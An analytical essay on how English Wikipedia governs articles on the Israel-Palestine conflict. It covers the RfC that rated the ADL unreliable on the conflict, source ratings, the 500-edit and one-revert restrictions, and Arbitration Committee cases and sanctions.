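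On 7 April another editor opened an RfC with the usual four options. The editor thought that different subjects might get different answers, so the discussion, preserved in a copy of *Reliable sources/Noticeboard*, had separate parts on the conflict, antisemitism, and the ADL's database of hate symbols. About 120 editors took part over two months, and their views ranged from defending the ADL in every context to rejecting it altogether.

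The editor who closed the discussion found the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) generally unreliable on the Israel-Palestine conflict. The editor saw substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a "pro-Israeli advocacy group" and had published misinformation that it never retracted, "to the point that it taints their reputation for accuracy and fact checking".

The closers found the ADL generally unreliable on antisemitism where it overlaps with the conflict, for instance when the ADL labels pro-Palestinian activists antisemitic. They found that it habitually conflated criticism of the Israeli government with antisemitism. Editors can "roughly" treat the ADL as reliable on antisemitism that has nothing to do with Israel or Zionism. They can also cite its hate symbol database for the existence of a symbol and simple facts about it, but not for more complex matters such as the symbol's history.

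So an editor can cite the ADL on a neo-Nazi group in Ohio but should not cite it on whether a campus protest against the war was antisemitic. This distinction is harder to apply to the ADL's totals of antisemitic incidents, because the ADL changed its method to count some pro-Palestinian protests. A single total can include both incidents on which editors can cite the ADL and incidents on which they should not.

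Some of the closers' reasons are better than others. Advocacy is a kind of bias, and under Wikipedia's rules the remedy for bias is attribution. Some participants also objected that the ADL relied on the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which critics consider broad enough to suppress pro-Palestinian speech. But openly applying a disputed definition is not a factual error, and an article can name the definition along with the result. Misinformation that the ADL failed to correct is a much better reason, because the guideline is about accuracy and corrections. Whether the downgrade was justified therefore depends mostly on how strong the evidence of uncorrected misinformation was.

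Early press reports made the decision look broader than it was. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported before the second close that an overwhelming majority of participants had found the ADL unreliable on antisemitism, its main subject. Goldman reported the same for CNN in *Wikipedia now labels the top Jewish civil rights group as an unreliable source*. The final decision was narrower than the vote because it left the ADL usable on antisemitism unconnected to Israel. JTA also grouped the ADL with the National Enquirer, Newsmax and Occupy Democrats, which, unlike the ADL, Wikipedia has deprecated.

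The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it and described the result as "a sad development for research and education" (Ginzburg, 2024, *In controversial move, Wikipedia deems ADL 'unreliable' due to Israel advocacy*). Greenblatt complained that the organisation had been "silenced". More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the downgrade, and the Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not intervene in the community's decisions about sources. The ADL has since published reports criticising Wikipedia. *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?*, a post on the blog The Wikipedian, argued that editors had certainly rebuked the ADL, but that people had exaggerated how severely, and that what happened next was up to the ADL's leaders.

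James Loeffler, a historian of modern Jewish history at Johns Hopkins University, called the decision a "significant hit" to the ADL's credibility. Dov Waxman, who teaches Israel studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, worried about what would happen if journalists also began to ignore the ADL's data while antisemitism was rising. Editors write ratings to help each other choose which sources to cite, but news organisations report them as judgments of the institution.

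Some activists also treated the decision as a victory. Jewish Insider's *Inside the war over Israel at Wikipedia* (2024) quotes members of a pro-Palestinian channel on the messaging app Discord congratulating each other, with one hoping that The Times of Israel would be next. The messages are a reason to check whether activists recruited people to take part, but they aren't evidence that the channel's members decided the result. The closers' arguments still have to be judged on the evidence about the ADL.

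### Sources on the other side

Editors have also given poor ratings to pro-Palestinian and anti-Israel outlets. They consider The Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian site, generally unreliable. They have deprecated Iranian state media, along with The Grayzone and MintPress News, two American sites that are fiercely critical of Israel. In March 2025, editors held an RfC on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard about the Euro-Mediterranean Human Rights Monitor, a group that has accused Israel of many abuses in Gaza. The RfC had the same four options as the one on the ADL. At the time, Wikipedia cited the group 89 times.

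Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera, but editors rate it generally reliable, in the same category as CNN. State funding alone therefore doesn't decide a rating, although the Iranian channels are rated lower. The list has long carried a caution that some editors consider Al Jazeera partisan on the Arab-Israeli conflict, especially in Arabic. Haaretz, the liberal Israeli newspaper, has had the same rating and a similar caution. Al Jazeera's rating matters most among the region's broadcasters because Israel kept foreign reporters from working independently in Gaza for most of the war, while Al Jazeera had its own staff there. If editors downgraded it, articles would lose a large share of the reporting from inside the territory.

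The ratings of advocacy groups are harder to defend. Editors rate Amnesty International as generally reliable, but advise considering attribution for its opinions in controversial cases. They rate NGO Monitor, a pro-Israel organisation that criticises groups like Amnesty, as generally unreliable, and the ADL as generally unreliable on the conflict. All three campaign, so campaigning can't explain the difference. A defender of the ratings would have to show that Amnesty's factual reporting is more accurate or that it corrects its mistakes more readily. That may well be true, but the noticeboard is poorly designed for testing it, because editors discuss each organisation separately, often years apart, with different participants and different examples of error. Editors could make the ratings much easier to defend by checking a similar sample of claims from each group.

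### A stricter rule for the history of Jews in Poland

In another bitter dispute, the Arbitration Committee went further than the list. Since 2023, its rule for articles on Polish history during the Second World War and on the history of Jews in Poland has favoured three kinds of source: articles in peer-reviewed journals, academic books from reputable publishers, and articles published by reputable institutions. If an editor removes any other source, nobody may put it back without first getting consensus on the article's talk page or at the reliable sources noticeboard.

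Suppose an article has for years cited a popular website for the claim that a certain village sheltered Jews during the war, and an editor removes the citation. Normally, the citation would stay if editors couldn't agree on whether to remove it. Under the stricter rule, it stays out until its supporters get consensus to restore it. A citation to a journal article on the same village could be restored without prior consensus.

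This suits a subject historians have studied for decades. It could also work for the 1948 war, which Israeli, Palestinian and other historians have written about extensively. It would work badly for an airstrike last week, because peer review takes months or years and almost every source would be a news report. Any qualified editor could remove reports from Reuters or Al Jazeera, and anyone who wanted them back would have to win a discussion each time. That would give a large advantage to the side that preferred a shorter article.

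### If editors choose the sources

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's estranged co-founder, has made the list a main target. "Abolish source blacklists" is the third of the reforms he proposed in 2025, which The Signpost summarised. In an essay quoted in The Week's *Wikipedia*, he said the list "blatantly favors left-leaning media", because it accepts MSNBC while largely barring Fox News and the New York Post. The Media Research Center, an American conservative group, makes a similar charge. Its article *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC* (Olohan, 2025) accused Wales of relying on the established press while playing down what amounts to a blacklist of right-leaning outlets. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, in the technology and politics publication Pirate Wires, objected that Wikipedia's verifiability rule gives enormous influence to whoever decides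 which sources count as reliable.

The complaints about particular outlets rest on an argument that Wikipedia's process is circular. Editors decide which sources are reliable, then measure how prominent a view is by counting how often it appears in those sources. If they have wrongly excluded the outlets that publish a view, the count will make the view look rare without revealing the mistake, and an article that gives it little space will fully comply with the neutrality policy.

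Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026) describes an older dispute among editors over whether to state as fact that Donald Trump had called some countries "shithole" countries. One editor wanted to add that two Republican senators who were in the room denied hearing it. Another refused because most reliable sources stated as fact that Trump had made the comment. The refusal applied the policy correctly and may have produced the right sentence, but someone who distrusts the choice of sources has no reason to accept the result.

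Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online manipulation, replied to Sanger in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Wikipedia's rules are public and that anyone who accepts neutrality and brings solid citations can take part. She also noted that Sanger wants editors to treat The Epoch Times, which they have deprecated, as reliable. Openness is an advantage because outsiders can read the whole ADL discussion and check each example, but it doesn't guarantee that participants are representative. In The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026), a veteran Dutch editor wrote that 150 participants is a meaningful turnout for an RfC on English Wikipedia, and that the amount of reading probably favours a small group of enthusiasts. By that standard, the 120 participants in the ADL discussion were a respectable turnout, but still a tiny, self-selected part of the community.

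Defenders can also point to ratings that don't follow party lines. Among left-wing sites, editors have deprecated Occupy Democrats and rate Daily Kos as generally unreliable. They rate The Wall Street Journal, The Times and The Daily Telegraph as generally reliable despite their conservative editorial pages. These examples refute the claim that editors reject every conservative source, but editors could still be stricter with one side overall.

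The ratings have large effects, even though the page that lists them is advisory. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023), Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found that after editors of English Wikipedia deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it fell by more than two thirds. A wrong rating therefore spreads quickly, since editors who remove the citations may never have read the discussion behind it.

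The evidence on political lean partly supports the critics. In *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2024), Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza compared the news outlets that Wikipedia cites with outside scores for political leaning and factual reliability. They found a moderate but systematic preference for liberal outlets, and differences in reliability did not account for it. The study measured citations, not the fairness of the list, so part of the preference could come from what editors read or can open without paying. The scores also describe a mostly American political divide, which is a poor guide to coverage of Gaza.

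In a 2023 history of English Wikipedia's rules, the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson described how winning early disputes can help one side win later ones. Editors who lost the early arguments grew frustrated and many left, so those who stayed decided the next disputes. Wikipedia became firmly opposed to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories and came to look liberal in American terms. Steinsson's account is largely a success story, because Wikipedia became more accurate about vaccines and other scientific subjects. But the same process would also drive out editors who had a reasonable case, and the losing side he described included editors sympathetic to conservatism as well as believers in conspiracies.

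On the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, two things limit the damage a bad rating can do. A newspaper's rating matters less where scholarship exists, as in the argument over "Gaza genocide", than it would in an article on a single battle. Editors can also use an unreliable source's claims indirectly. If The New York Times reports the ADL's figures and explains how the ADL counted, editors can cite the newspaper and attribute the figures to the ADL. A source's view is left out entirely only if the accepted sources don't report it either.

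Abolishing the list would not remove the circularity. Editors would still have to decide whether The Epoch Times or The Electronic Intifada was good enough for a given sentence, and they would do so across thousands of talk pages, where bias would be harder to see. If they accepted every source equally, they could not tell a majority view from that of a well-funded minority with many websites. A more promising remedy is to check the first step against something other than editors' opinions, such as error rates in matched samples of reporting, and to require closers to assess a source's accuracy separately from its politics. The ADL close combined the two, so people who agree about the organisation's mistakes can still disagree about its rating.

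## Limits on who may edit and how often

Source ratings apply across all of Wikipedia. The Arbitration Committee has also written rules specifically for the Arab-Israeli conflict, which apply to everyone on every page about it, including pages where nobody has misbehaved. The strictest rule bars most people from editing the subject.

### The 500-edit threshold

Wikipedia calls its 30-day, 500-edit threshold the extended-confirmed restriction. The 500 edits can be to articles on any subject. The Committee adopted the threshold in 2015, in its third case on the conflict. The original wording barred people without accounts, and accounts below the threshold, from editing any page that "could be reasonably construed" as related to the conflict. By that December, editors were arguing about how to enforce it, as Wikipedia's *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment/Archive 89* shows. When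 the Committee finished its fifth case in January 2025, the threshold was about nine years old, but JTA described it as "a new restriction", and The Jerusalem Post carried the same sentence.

At first the software could not enforce the rule. Administrators could semi-protect a page, which stops unregistered users and very new accounts, but a moderately determined person could easily get past that with a sockpuppet account. Volunteers had also built a filter that rejected edits from accounts below the threshold, but only on articles someone had manually added to its list. Everywhere else, an experienced editor had to notice a newcomer's edit and revert it. The volunteer who worked on the filter pointed out that this was unfair to newcomers, who still saw an edit button and might write something substantial before learning that they weren't allowed to.

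By the time of the fourth case, in December 2019, Wikipedia had extended-confirmed protection, which prevents anyone below the threshold from editing a page. The Arbitration Committee's *Arbitration/Requests/Case/Palestine-Israel articles 4/Proposed decision* made this the preferred way to enforce the restriction but did not require it. In September 2021, according to Wikipedia's general sanctions page, the Committee adopted a standard procedure for applying the same restriction to other subjects, and what editors had called the "500/30 rule" got its present name.

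The fifth case, in January 2025, added protection by default. Wikipedia's protection policy says that in most cases administrators should not start with this setting, and should use it where semi-protection has already failed. Articles squarely about the Arab-Israeli conflict now get it without any prior disruption. This changed little for prominent articles. According to a draft for The Signpost, on 4 January 2024 an administrator locked the article that became "Gaza genocide", six days after its creation. The change matters more for quiet pages, such as an article that perhaps three people edit in a year about a village that emptied in 1948. Default protection does at least address the old complaint about the edit button, since newcomers now learn of the rule before writing anything.

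### What newcomers can still do

A newcomer can make an edit request, a note on the article's talk page asking for a specific change. Suppose a student in Ramallah with 40 edits sees that the article on the West Bank barrier gives the wrong year for a court ruling. She can post the correct year with a source, and an editor above the threshold will decide whether to add it. If editors are holding a request for comment (RfC) on what to call the barrier, she can read it but not take part.

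The Committee's 2019 text allowed newcomers to post "constructive comments" on talk pages as well as edit requests, although it already barred them from RfCs, deletion debates and noticeboards. The current warning in Wikipedia's Arab–Israeli arbitration enforcement template is stricter. It bars newcomers from both editing and discussion of the conflict across the whole site, and edit requests are the only exception. One of the Committee's clerks said that even creating a draft article on the topic breaks the rule, as Bri noted in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (2025).

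### One revert, a thousand words

On most of Wikipedia, an editor may revert a page up to three times in 24 hours, but on pages about the Israel-Palestine conflict the limit is one. The Arbitration Committee included this one-revert rule in the general sanctions it voted on in December 2019.

Suppose an editor adds a sentence to the barrier article on Monday morning saying that the barrier reduced suicide bombings. At 10:00 a second editor removes it, and at 11:00 the first editor puts it back. Each has now used the one revert allowed in 24 hours, whereas the ordinary limit would allow each of them two more. The second editor has to wait until 10:00 on Tuesday to remove the sentence again, and the only useful thing to do in the meantime is to make a case on the talk page. Reverting at 10:01 on Tuesday would be within the limit, but an administrator could still treat it as edit warring if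 it became a habit.

The disputed sentence stays up for most of that day, so the rule gives an advantage to whoever makes the last permitted revert. The limit also applies to each editor rather than to the page, so a third editor could remove the sentence at 11:05 on Monday and a fourth could restore it. Four editors who agree can therefore make four times as many reverts as someone working alone.

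Reverts that enforce the 500-edit threshold don't count towards the limit. An established editor can therefore undo a newcomer's changes as often as necessary, whether they vandalize the article or add a correct date. In the 2015–16 debate, one editor said that just mentioning the Committee's ruling was enough to "win" any content dispute.

The Committee also capped what each editor could write in a formal discussion, such as an RfC or a debate over an article's title, at 1,000 words. The cap was due to expire on 15 November 2026, and it is unclear whether the Committee renewed it. Bri's *Palestine-Israel articles 5* (2024) illustrates the problem the cap addressed. It describes an analysis of 12 "tortuous" threads from June to October 2024 on the talk page for the article on Zionism. Someone had submitted the analysis to the fifth case, presenting the threads as a "microcosm" of the whole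 topic. In its own proceedings, the Committee limits most submissions to 500 words, partly because arbitrators have so much to read.

A cap of 1,000 words per person stops one person from dominating a discussion, but it does little to limit the total length. The RfC on the Anti-Defamation League had about 120 participants, who could have written a total of about 120,000 words without anyone breaking the limit.

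Like the one-revert rule, the word cap applies to each account separately, which makes extra accounts more valuable. Someone who could create ten accounts in an afternoon could make ten reverts a day and write 10,000 words in every RfC. The 500-edit threshold makes each of those accounts slow to prepare. This is probably the best reason for having the threshold alongside the other limits, and it applies however well newcomers write.

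### Which pages the rules cover

Under the 2019 decision, the rules cover every article whose topic relates to the Arab-Israeli conflict, "broadly interpreted", as well as related passages and discussions on other pages, except editors' own user pages. They would not normally cover an article about an Israeli football club. If the article had a paragraph about the club playing matches in a West Bank settlement, the rules would cover that paragraph, and the student in Ramallah could correct the list of the club's managers but not the paragraph.

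Locking the whole page would be excessive in such a case, so under the decision, editors should invoke the rules on these pages only when there is disruption. They put a warning on the page and can, if necessary, mark the affected passage with a comment visible only in the page's source code. Any editor can add the warning, but only an uninvolved administrator can remove it. The drafters were trying to simplify an earlier scheme that distinguished pages "broadly construed" as related to the conflict from those "reasonably construed" as related to it, a distinction the arbitrators agreed had been "unintuitive and unhelpful".

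Editors can still disagree about what "broadly" covers. On 28 February 2026, an editor asked the Committee whether fighting between Israel and Iran was covered when no Arab country was directly involved. Administrators had already been treating it as covered, and one had just locked the article "Alleged assassination of Ali Khamenei", about Iran's supreme leader. The statements are on Wikipedia's *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment* page.

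Some editors objected that Iran is not an Arab country. They mostly agreed that the subject needed special rules, but wanted the Committee to change the scope openly instead of stretching the word "Arab". Others replied that the two conflicts can't be separated. Iran supports Hamas, and Israel's prime minister had cited Iran's arming of groups in Gaza, Lebanon and elsewhere to justify the attacks. One editor added that the link was older than the Islamic Republic, because the Shah's ties to Israel had been a central theme of the clerics' campaign against him.

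The request closed on 20 March. For enforcement purposes, the Arab-Israeli conflict now includes the "Iran–Israel proxy conflict" and anything broadly related to it, including the 2026 Iran war. This was the practical answer, since most of the same editors and arguments were likely to appear on both sets of pages. But the decision took almost three weeks during a war, and it didn't deal with every case raised. One editor had asked about Iranian cyberattacks on American targets and attacks on American forces in Iraq, and had suggested a separate contentious topic for Iran. Administrators will have to decide how far "broadly" extends under the Committee's wording.

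Another editor warned against the opposite mistake of applying the restriction to all Israeli and Palestinian politics. Israeli income tax policy and Palestinian traffic management have little to do with the conflict, and people who know about them may not have 500 edits.

### Fewer bad edits, fewer editors

Several people with experience of the topic think the restrictions have worked. One arbitrator wrote in December 2019 that the area "isn't as bad as it used to be because of those sanctions". The editor who warned about income tax was glad that the threshold "prevents most of the fire". These are informed opinions, but neither person gave figures. The arbitrator was also judging the Committee's own rules, almost four years before the war in Gaza.

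The threshold can do little about established editors who behave badly. All eight editors the Committee barred in January 2025 must have met it, or they could not have edited the topic long enough to become a problem. If the restriction has reduced vandalism and crude propaganda, the remaining disputes are between people who know the rules well.

There is better evidence on the harm done by much lower barriers. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021), Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw studied 136 wikis, none of them Wikipedia, that suddenly began requiring people to log in before editing. The change deterred a large share of the low-quality contributions, but most of the contributions the wikis lost were of higher quality. This result may not carry over to an article about Gaza, where a bigger share of newcomers presumably come to promote one side. But a 500-edit requirement could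 also deter more good contributions than a login requirement does, because making 500 edits takes most people months and registering an account takes a minute.

Editors predicted this drawback when the threshold was new. One said that the Committee had, in effect, banned seven billion people from a topic, and compared it to keeping everyone under 60 out of parks because some young people drop litter. Another pointed to an edit by someone below the threshold that had updated the State of Palestine's figure on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of living standards. Edit requests still allow routine, useful corrections like this one, but only if the person makes a request and somebody answers it.

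The threshold is also a poor test of good faith, because it measures activity. A person who fixes one comma a minute can make 500 edits in a little over eight hours and then wait for the rest of the 30 days to pass. Administrators watch for this, and in January 2025 they removed extended-confirmed status from one account and told its owner to make 500 "substantive" edits outside the topic before appealing, according to Wikipedia's arbitration enforcement log. But they have to notice the pattern first, and someone who spreads trivial edits over several months, perhaps with organised help, will look much like an ordinary hobbyist. A retired diplomat who wants to correct two articles is less likely to make 500 edits first.

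People on both sides of the conflict complain about who is missing. The World Jewish Congress, an international federation of Jewish communities, has reportedly objected that the rules shut out knowledgeable Israelis. An editor of the topic interviewed by The Signpost described a shortage of Palestinian and Arab viewpoints. Both complaints could be correct. A historian in Tel Aviv and one in Gaza City would both need the time, fluent English and patience to make 500 edits before editing these articles. But if the editors who already qualify lean one way, making it harder for others to join them will tend to preserve that lean.

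Israel National News' *ADL* (2026) reported the Anti-Defamation League's claim in October that 19 active accounts were shaping how Wikipedia frames Israel, Hamas and the October 7 attacks. The League has been in open conflict with Wikipedia since editors downgraded it as a source, so its judgment about which framing is biased needs checking. The number is plausible, but the threshold may not have created this group, since a few committed people often write most of a Wikipedia article on any subject. To show that the threshold was responsible, someone would have to compare similar articles with and without it.

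Default protection has made it easier to study the effect of locking an article. Since January 2025 administrators have had a reason to lock articles with no recent history of disruption, so a researcher could compare those pages before and after the lock. If the number of editors fell but reverts barely did, the default would be hard to justify for those pages. Administrators could then go back to locking an article only when disruption starts, as they do for most other subjects.

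The case for keeping the lock is much stronger for actively disputed articles, because the limits on reverts and words would be easy to evade without it. The ban on discussion is harder to defend. A newcomer's comment on a talk page doesn't change what readers see in the article, and the editors who close discussions are supposed to disregard bad arguments. Letting newcomers comment again, as the 2019 rule did, would give established editors more to read and attract some abuse. It would also let someone who has lived beside the barrier, or studied it for 20 years, tell the article's editors that they have missed something.

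## Arbitration and sanctions on editors

The limits on reverts and on who may edit apply to everybody, but an experienced editor can stay within them while insulting colleagues or misrepresenting sources, so Wikipedia also sanctions individual editors. The main sanction in this subject is the topic ban, which bars an editor from one subject everywhere on the site. Someone with a topic ban from the Arab-Israeli conflict can't edit the article on the West Bank barrier, discuss it on the talk page, or edit the paragraph about matches played in settlements in an article on an Israeli football club. They can still edit articles on unrelated subjects, which a site ban would also prevent.

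Because the conflict is a designated contentious topic, any uninvolved administrator can impose a topic ban, provided the editor already knew about the special rules. Disputes that administrators cannot resolve go to the Arbitration Committee, which Jimmy Wales created in December 2003 to take over decisions he had made himself. Under *Arbitration/Policy/Update and ratification*, which editors approved in 2011, the committee's decisions are final, and it mainly handles serious conduct disputes that nobody else has been able to settle.

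### How a case proceeds

Suppose an editor believes three others are working as a team on the barrier article. Each makes the one revert a day that the rules allow, so their wording always comes back. She has argued on the talk page and reported them to administrators without result, so she asks the Committee to open a case.

An editor's request for arbitration names the people involved and describes the history of the dispute. Other editors may comment, and the arbitrators vote on whether to accept the case. Votes to accept normally have to outnumber votes to decline by four, so if two arbitrators decline, six must accept. According to *Arbitration Committee/Party Guide/Introduction*, the Committee's guide for parties, arbitrators usually decline a dispute that nobody has tried to settle elsewhere.

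If the arbitrators accept a case, volunteer clerks open the case pages and announce the scope, the deadlines and the list of parties. Being named a party is not an accusation, and the editor who asked for the case is usually a party too. But the list matters because the Committee doesn't sanction individuals who aren't on it.

In the evidence phase she submits diffs, links that each show what one edit changed. Her submission must stay within limits on words and diffs. The arbitrators don't promise to investigate for themselves, so a good case can fail because she put it together badly. If the three editors ignore the proceedings, the case will often go ahead without their side. A workshop usually follows, where editors analyse the evidence and suggest what the Committee should decide.

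Arbitrators then draft a proposed decision that restates the relevant policies, sets out findings about what each party did, and lists remedies, from a reminder or warning up to a site ban. They vote on each item separately, so they can find that one of the three editors edit warred but reject a ban for it. To pass, an item needs a majority of the arbitrators who are active and have not stepped aside. A final vote closes the case, and the items that have passed take effect.

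Ordinary administrators enforce the result. If an editor with a topic ban edits the barrier article, anyone can report it at the arbitration enforcement noticeboard. An administrator can then block the account for up to a month at first, and for up to a year after repeated violations. An editor sanctioned by an administrator can appeal to that administrator, then to other administrators, and finally to the Committee. Someone unhappy with a ruling by the Committee itself can only ask it to reconsider, and Wikipedia's arbitration policy lets it refuse or require a minimum wait first.

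The Committee works differently from a court, although news reports often call it Wikipedia's supreme court. Its earlier decisions don't bind it, and arbitrators are meant to consider what will help Wikipedia in future, not what somebody deserves. Bad behaviour during the case counts against a party, and the guide compares this to a defendant in an assault trial who starts punching witnesses. The guide also warns parties that arguing about flaws in the process is usually a waste of time and will make arbitrators look "dimly" on them. This advice is candid, but it reflects a bad feature in a tribunal, because the people most likely to notice procedural faults have a reason to keep quiet.

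### Judging conduct without judging content

The Committee's founding limit is that it "does not rule on content". It can ban an editor for their conduct in a dispute over the first sentence of the "Gaza genocide" article, but it can't decide what that sentence says. Arbitrators are not subject experts, and if an elected panel ruled on whether Israel was committing genocide, its annual election would probably become a vote on that question.

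In *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder*, a statistical study of the Committee's decisions, the law scholars David Hoffman and Salil Mehra found that the Committee had generally kept to this limit and that its remedies tended to match the type of misconduct. But the study predates three of the five cases on this conflict.

Arbitrators can easily establish much of the misconduct without knowing anything about the Middle East, because they can count reverts and recognise insults. According to the Times of Israel, the misconduct in the 2025 ruling included editors repeatedly overriding each other's revisions, making personal insults, and unilaterally closing a debate to lock in particular changes.

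Misrepresenting a source is harder to treat as conduct alone. Under the guide, an editor who lies about a source may be sanctioned for the lie. In its 2023 case on the history of Jews in Poland, the Committee confirmed that manipulating sources is a conduct issue, and gave three editors topic bans. But to establish that an editor lied, an arbitrator has to read the source, decide what it means and compare it with the article.

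Suppose an editor writes that the barrier ended suicide bombings, and cites a study whose author found that bombings fell after construction began but credited several causes. The arbitrator can check the sentence against the study without knowing why bombings fell, and the sentence plainly overstates the finding. It is much less clear from one edit whether the editor lied, was careless or summarized clumsily. If the same editor has made 20 such mistakes and all of them favor the same side, carelessness is no longer a good explanation. But by then the arbitrator has judged 20 sentences about the conflict against their sources and formed a view of what an accurate version would look like.

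Slanted editing is even harder to judge when every sentence is accurate, because an editor can quote sources faithfully but choose only the ones that help one side. The draft decision in the Wikipedia Arbitration Committee's 2019 case provided for bans for "sustained aggressive point-of-view editing". It also included a principle that articles do not become neutral just by presenting several viewpoints, especially from polarised sources. Applying either seems to require some idea of what a neutral article would contain. In practice, the Committee can look for behaviour that tends to come with slanted editing, such as edit warring, so a rude editor who is right about the sources is at greater risk of a ban than a patient, polite one who is slanting the article.

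The Signpost's *Content arbitration* (2005) describes an arbitrator's proposal for a "Content Committee" that could rule on what articles contained. Part of the reasoning was that the system had become better at dealing with the worst troublemakers, so some of the remaining cases came down to disagreements about content. That reasoning fits the Israel-Palestine disputes well. Wikipedia never created the committee, and it would have had its own troubles with these disputes, because the losing side in each one would have known whom to lobby.

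### The cases from 2008 to 2019

The Committee has held five full cases on the conflict. The first, in 2008, gave administrators wide discretion to sanction editors working on the subject. The second, in 2009, was called "West Bank - Judea and Samaria". Both are names for the same territory, and the Israeli government uses the second. The third case, in 2015, produced the 500-edit threshold.

By the fourth Palestine-Israel case, in 2019, editors were complaining that the accumulated rules had become too complicated and confusing to enforce. *Arbitration/Requests/Case/Palestine-Israel articles 4/Workshop* lists the clarity and effectiveness of the existing remedies as the main scope of the case, and the Committee mostly merged and reworded those remedies. It kept a principle from earlier rulings, "At wit's end", which allows "seemingly draconian measures" once every reasonable attempt to control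 a dispute has failed. One arbitrator wondered whether the Committee could ever "return from the end of our wit", and concluded that the sanctions had to stay.

The Committee also repeated its advice from the first case that editors who can't write neutrally about a subject should consider leaving it alone for a while. In the 2019 wording, someone edit warring over a war between Side X and Side Y might write about the cultural heritage of Side X instead. Five years later, the Committee turned something close to this advice into a sanction.

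### The fifth case

The fifth case began with the administrators who handle arbitration enforcement. During 2024 they twice referred disputes about the conflict to the Committee because they couldn't resolve them. In *Analyzing commonalities of some contentious topics* (2025), an editor writing as Barkeep49 reviewed every enforcement request closed between 1 January and 16 December 2024. Of the 173 requests, 81 concerned this conflict and 18 concerned gender, the next largest subject.

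The disputes that administrators referred to the Committee all involved more than two editors, whereas the noticeboard is designed for one person reporting another. Barkeep49 had expected the hardest requests to have stayed open unusually long, attracted too much text or drawn too many administrators, but these hypotheses were basically all wrong. Requests about the conflict took an average of six days to close, the same as requests overall, and the referred ones were not the slowest. Three of the year's five slowest requests were about the conflict and involved many editors, and administrators seem to have settled two of them only by concentrating on one or two people and treating everyone else as a single group.

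When administrators examine the members of a team of editors one at a time, none of them may appear to have done much, so a heavy workload was not quite the problem. A full case lets the Arbitration Committee look at all of them together, which is probably the best argument for having held one.

The evidence phase ran until 14 December 2024. The analysis Bri described, of 12 discussions about the Zionism article, found debates that lasted for months, the same people returning repeatedly, and major problems with sockpuppets, which are extra accounts used to fake support or evade bans. Another submission covered recent discussions about renaming articles on the conflict and found factions that voted according to their views on the conflict. A third concerned an article on a topic beyond the Middle East, "Genocide of indigenous peoples", where editors had edit warred and held one RfC after another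 until their opponents wore out.

The submissions vary in how strongly they show misconduct. Sockpuppetry is misconduct whatever position the account argued for. Factional voting is weaker evidence, because honest editors with different views of the conflict may well read the same sources differently and vote accordingly. The repeated RfCs fall in between, because outsiders can't easily tell persistence from a plan to exhaust the other side.

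The Committee closed the case on 23 January 2025, 12 days after its target date for a decision, and gave eight editors topic bans. News reports described six of them as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israel, but those labels played no part in the ruling. The split alone does not show that pro-Palestinian editors behaved worse or that the process was harder on them. Either conclusion would require knowing how many active editors each side had and whether the people who submitted evidence had examined both sides equally closely.

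The arbitrators disagreed most about whether to also ban one editor from the whole site, which they voted against 8–6. A majority then agreed on what Bri called a "suspended site ban". The editor could stay, but if somebody brought a new complaint, the Committee could impose the ban by a short motion without another case. This is a strong threat, and it gives the editor's opponents a lot of power because they can choose when to complain. Within about two weeks, editors had written nearly 60 kilobytes of comments on the decision, or very roughly 10,000 words.

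### A sanction that needs no misconduct

The case also created the balanced editing restriction. An editor under it may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30-day period on pages about the conflict. The count includes edits to articles, drafts and their talk pages. An editor who makes 30 counted edits about the conflict in that period must therefore make at least 60 on other subjects.

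An administrator can impose the restriction without finding that the editor broke a rule. The administrator only has to judge that Wikipedia would be better off if that person did less in this subject. This is a change, because every other sanction on individuals in the topic area begins with a finding of wrongdoing. The restriction suits a familiar kind of editor, one who is constantly involved in arguments but whose conduct is never quite bad enough for a ban. It also lets administrators act without the 20-sentence comparison of edits and sources that a finding of slanted editing would require.

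One objection to the one-third limit is that it restricts people who have done nothing wrong, based on one administrator's prediction. It also affects editors very unevenly. Somebody who makes 900 edits a month can still make 300 about the conflict, which is enough to dominate several articles. A historian of the 1948 war who makes nine careful edits a month, all within their expertise, would have to cut back to three or start editing articles on other subjects. The other two thirds can also be trivial, so an editor who wants to make 30 edits on Gaza can make 60 punctuation fixes in unrelated articles.

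There is still little evidence of how the restriction has worked in practice. It would be better judged by whether the talk pages a restricted editor used to frequent became calmer, and whether the editor's new edits elsewhere were substantive, than by how often administrators have imposed it. If most of the new edits are trivial, such as comma corrections, the restriction mainly inconveniences editors. That could still be worthwhile, since it would at least take up time that might otherwise go into arguments.

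### Sanctions since the fifth case

Sanctions have continued since January 2025, including another topic ban in May 2026. Some of the later bans were for activity outside Wikipedia. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) covers two site bans by the Committee, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* covers one by the wider community.

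None of these sanctions changes an article. If an editor spent five years rewriting the page on Hamas and then receives a topic ban, the ban does not undo those edits. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) objected to this as soon as the fifth case closed. It welcomed the topic bans and called on Wikipedia to start undoing the harm it believed the editors had caused. It also said that several of them had been among the "chief instigators" of what it called a campaign against the ADL.

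### "Damage Done"

*Damage Done* (2026), an October study by the ADL's Center for Technology and Society, reported that six editors from a group the ADL had earlier accused of coordinated bias had topic bans and three had site bans. It found that nobody had systematically reviewed the work of any of them.

The researchers checked how much of one editor's work remained after the editor received a topic ban and then a site ban (Adelson, 2026, *The October 7 Massacre, Hamas and the Bibas Family*, Ynet, in Hebrew). They looked at six articles: "Israel", "Hamas", "Zionism", "Jews", "Gaza war" and "October 7 attacks". Of the 382 edits they were able to examine, 346, or about 91%, were still in place as of August 2026.

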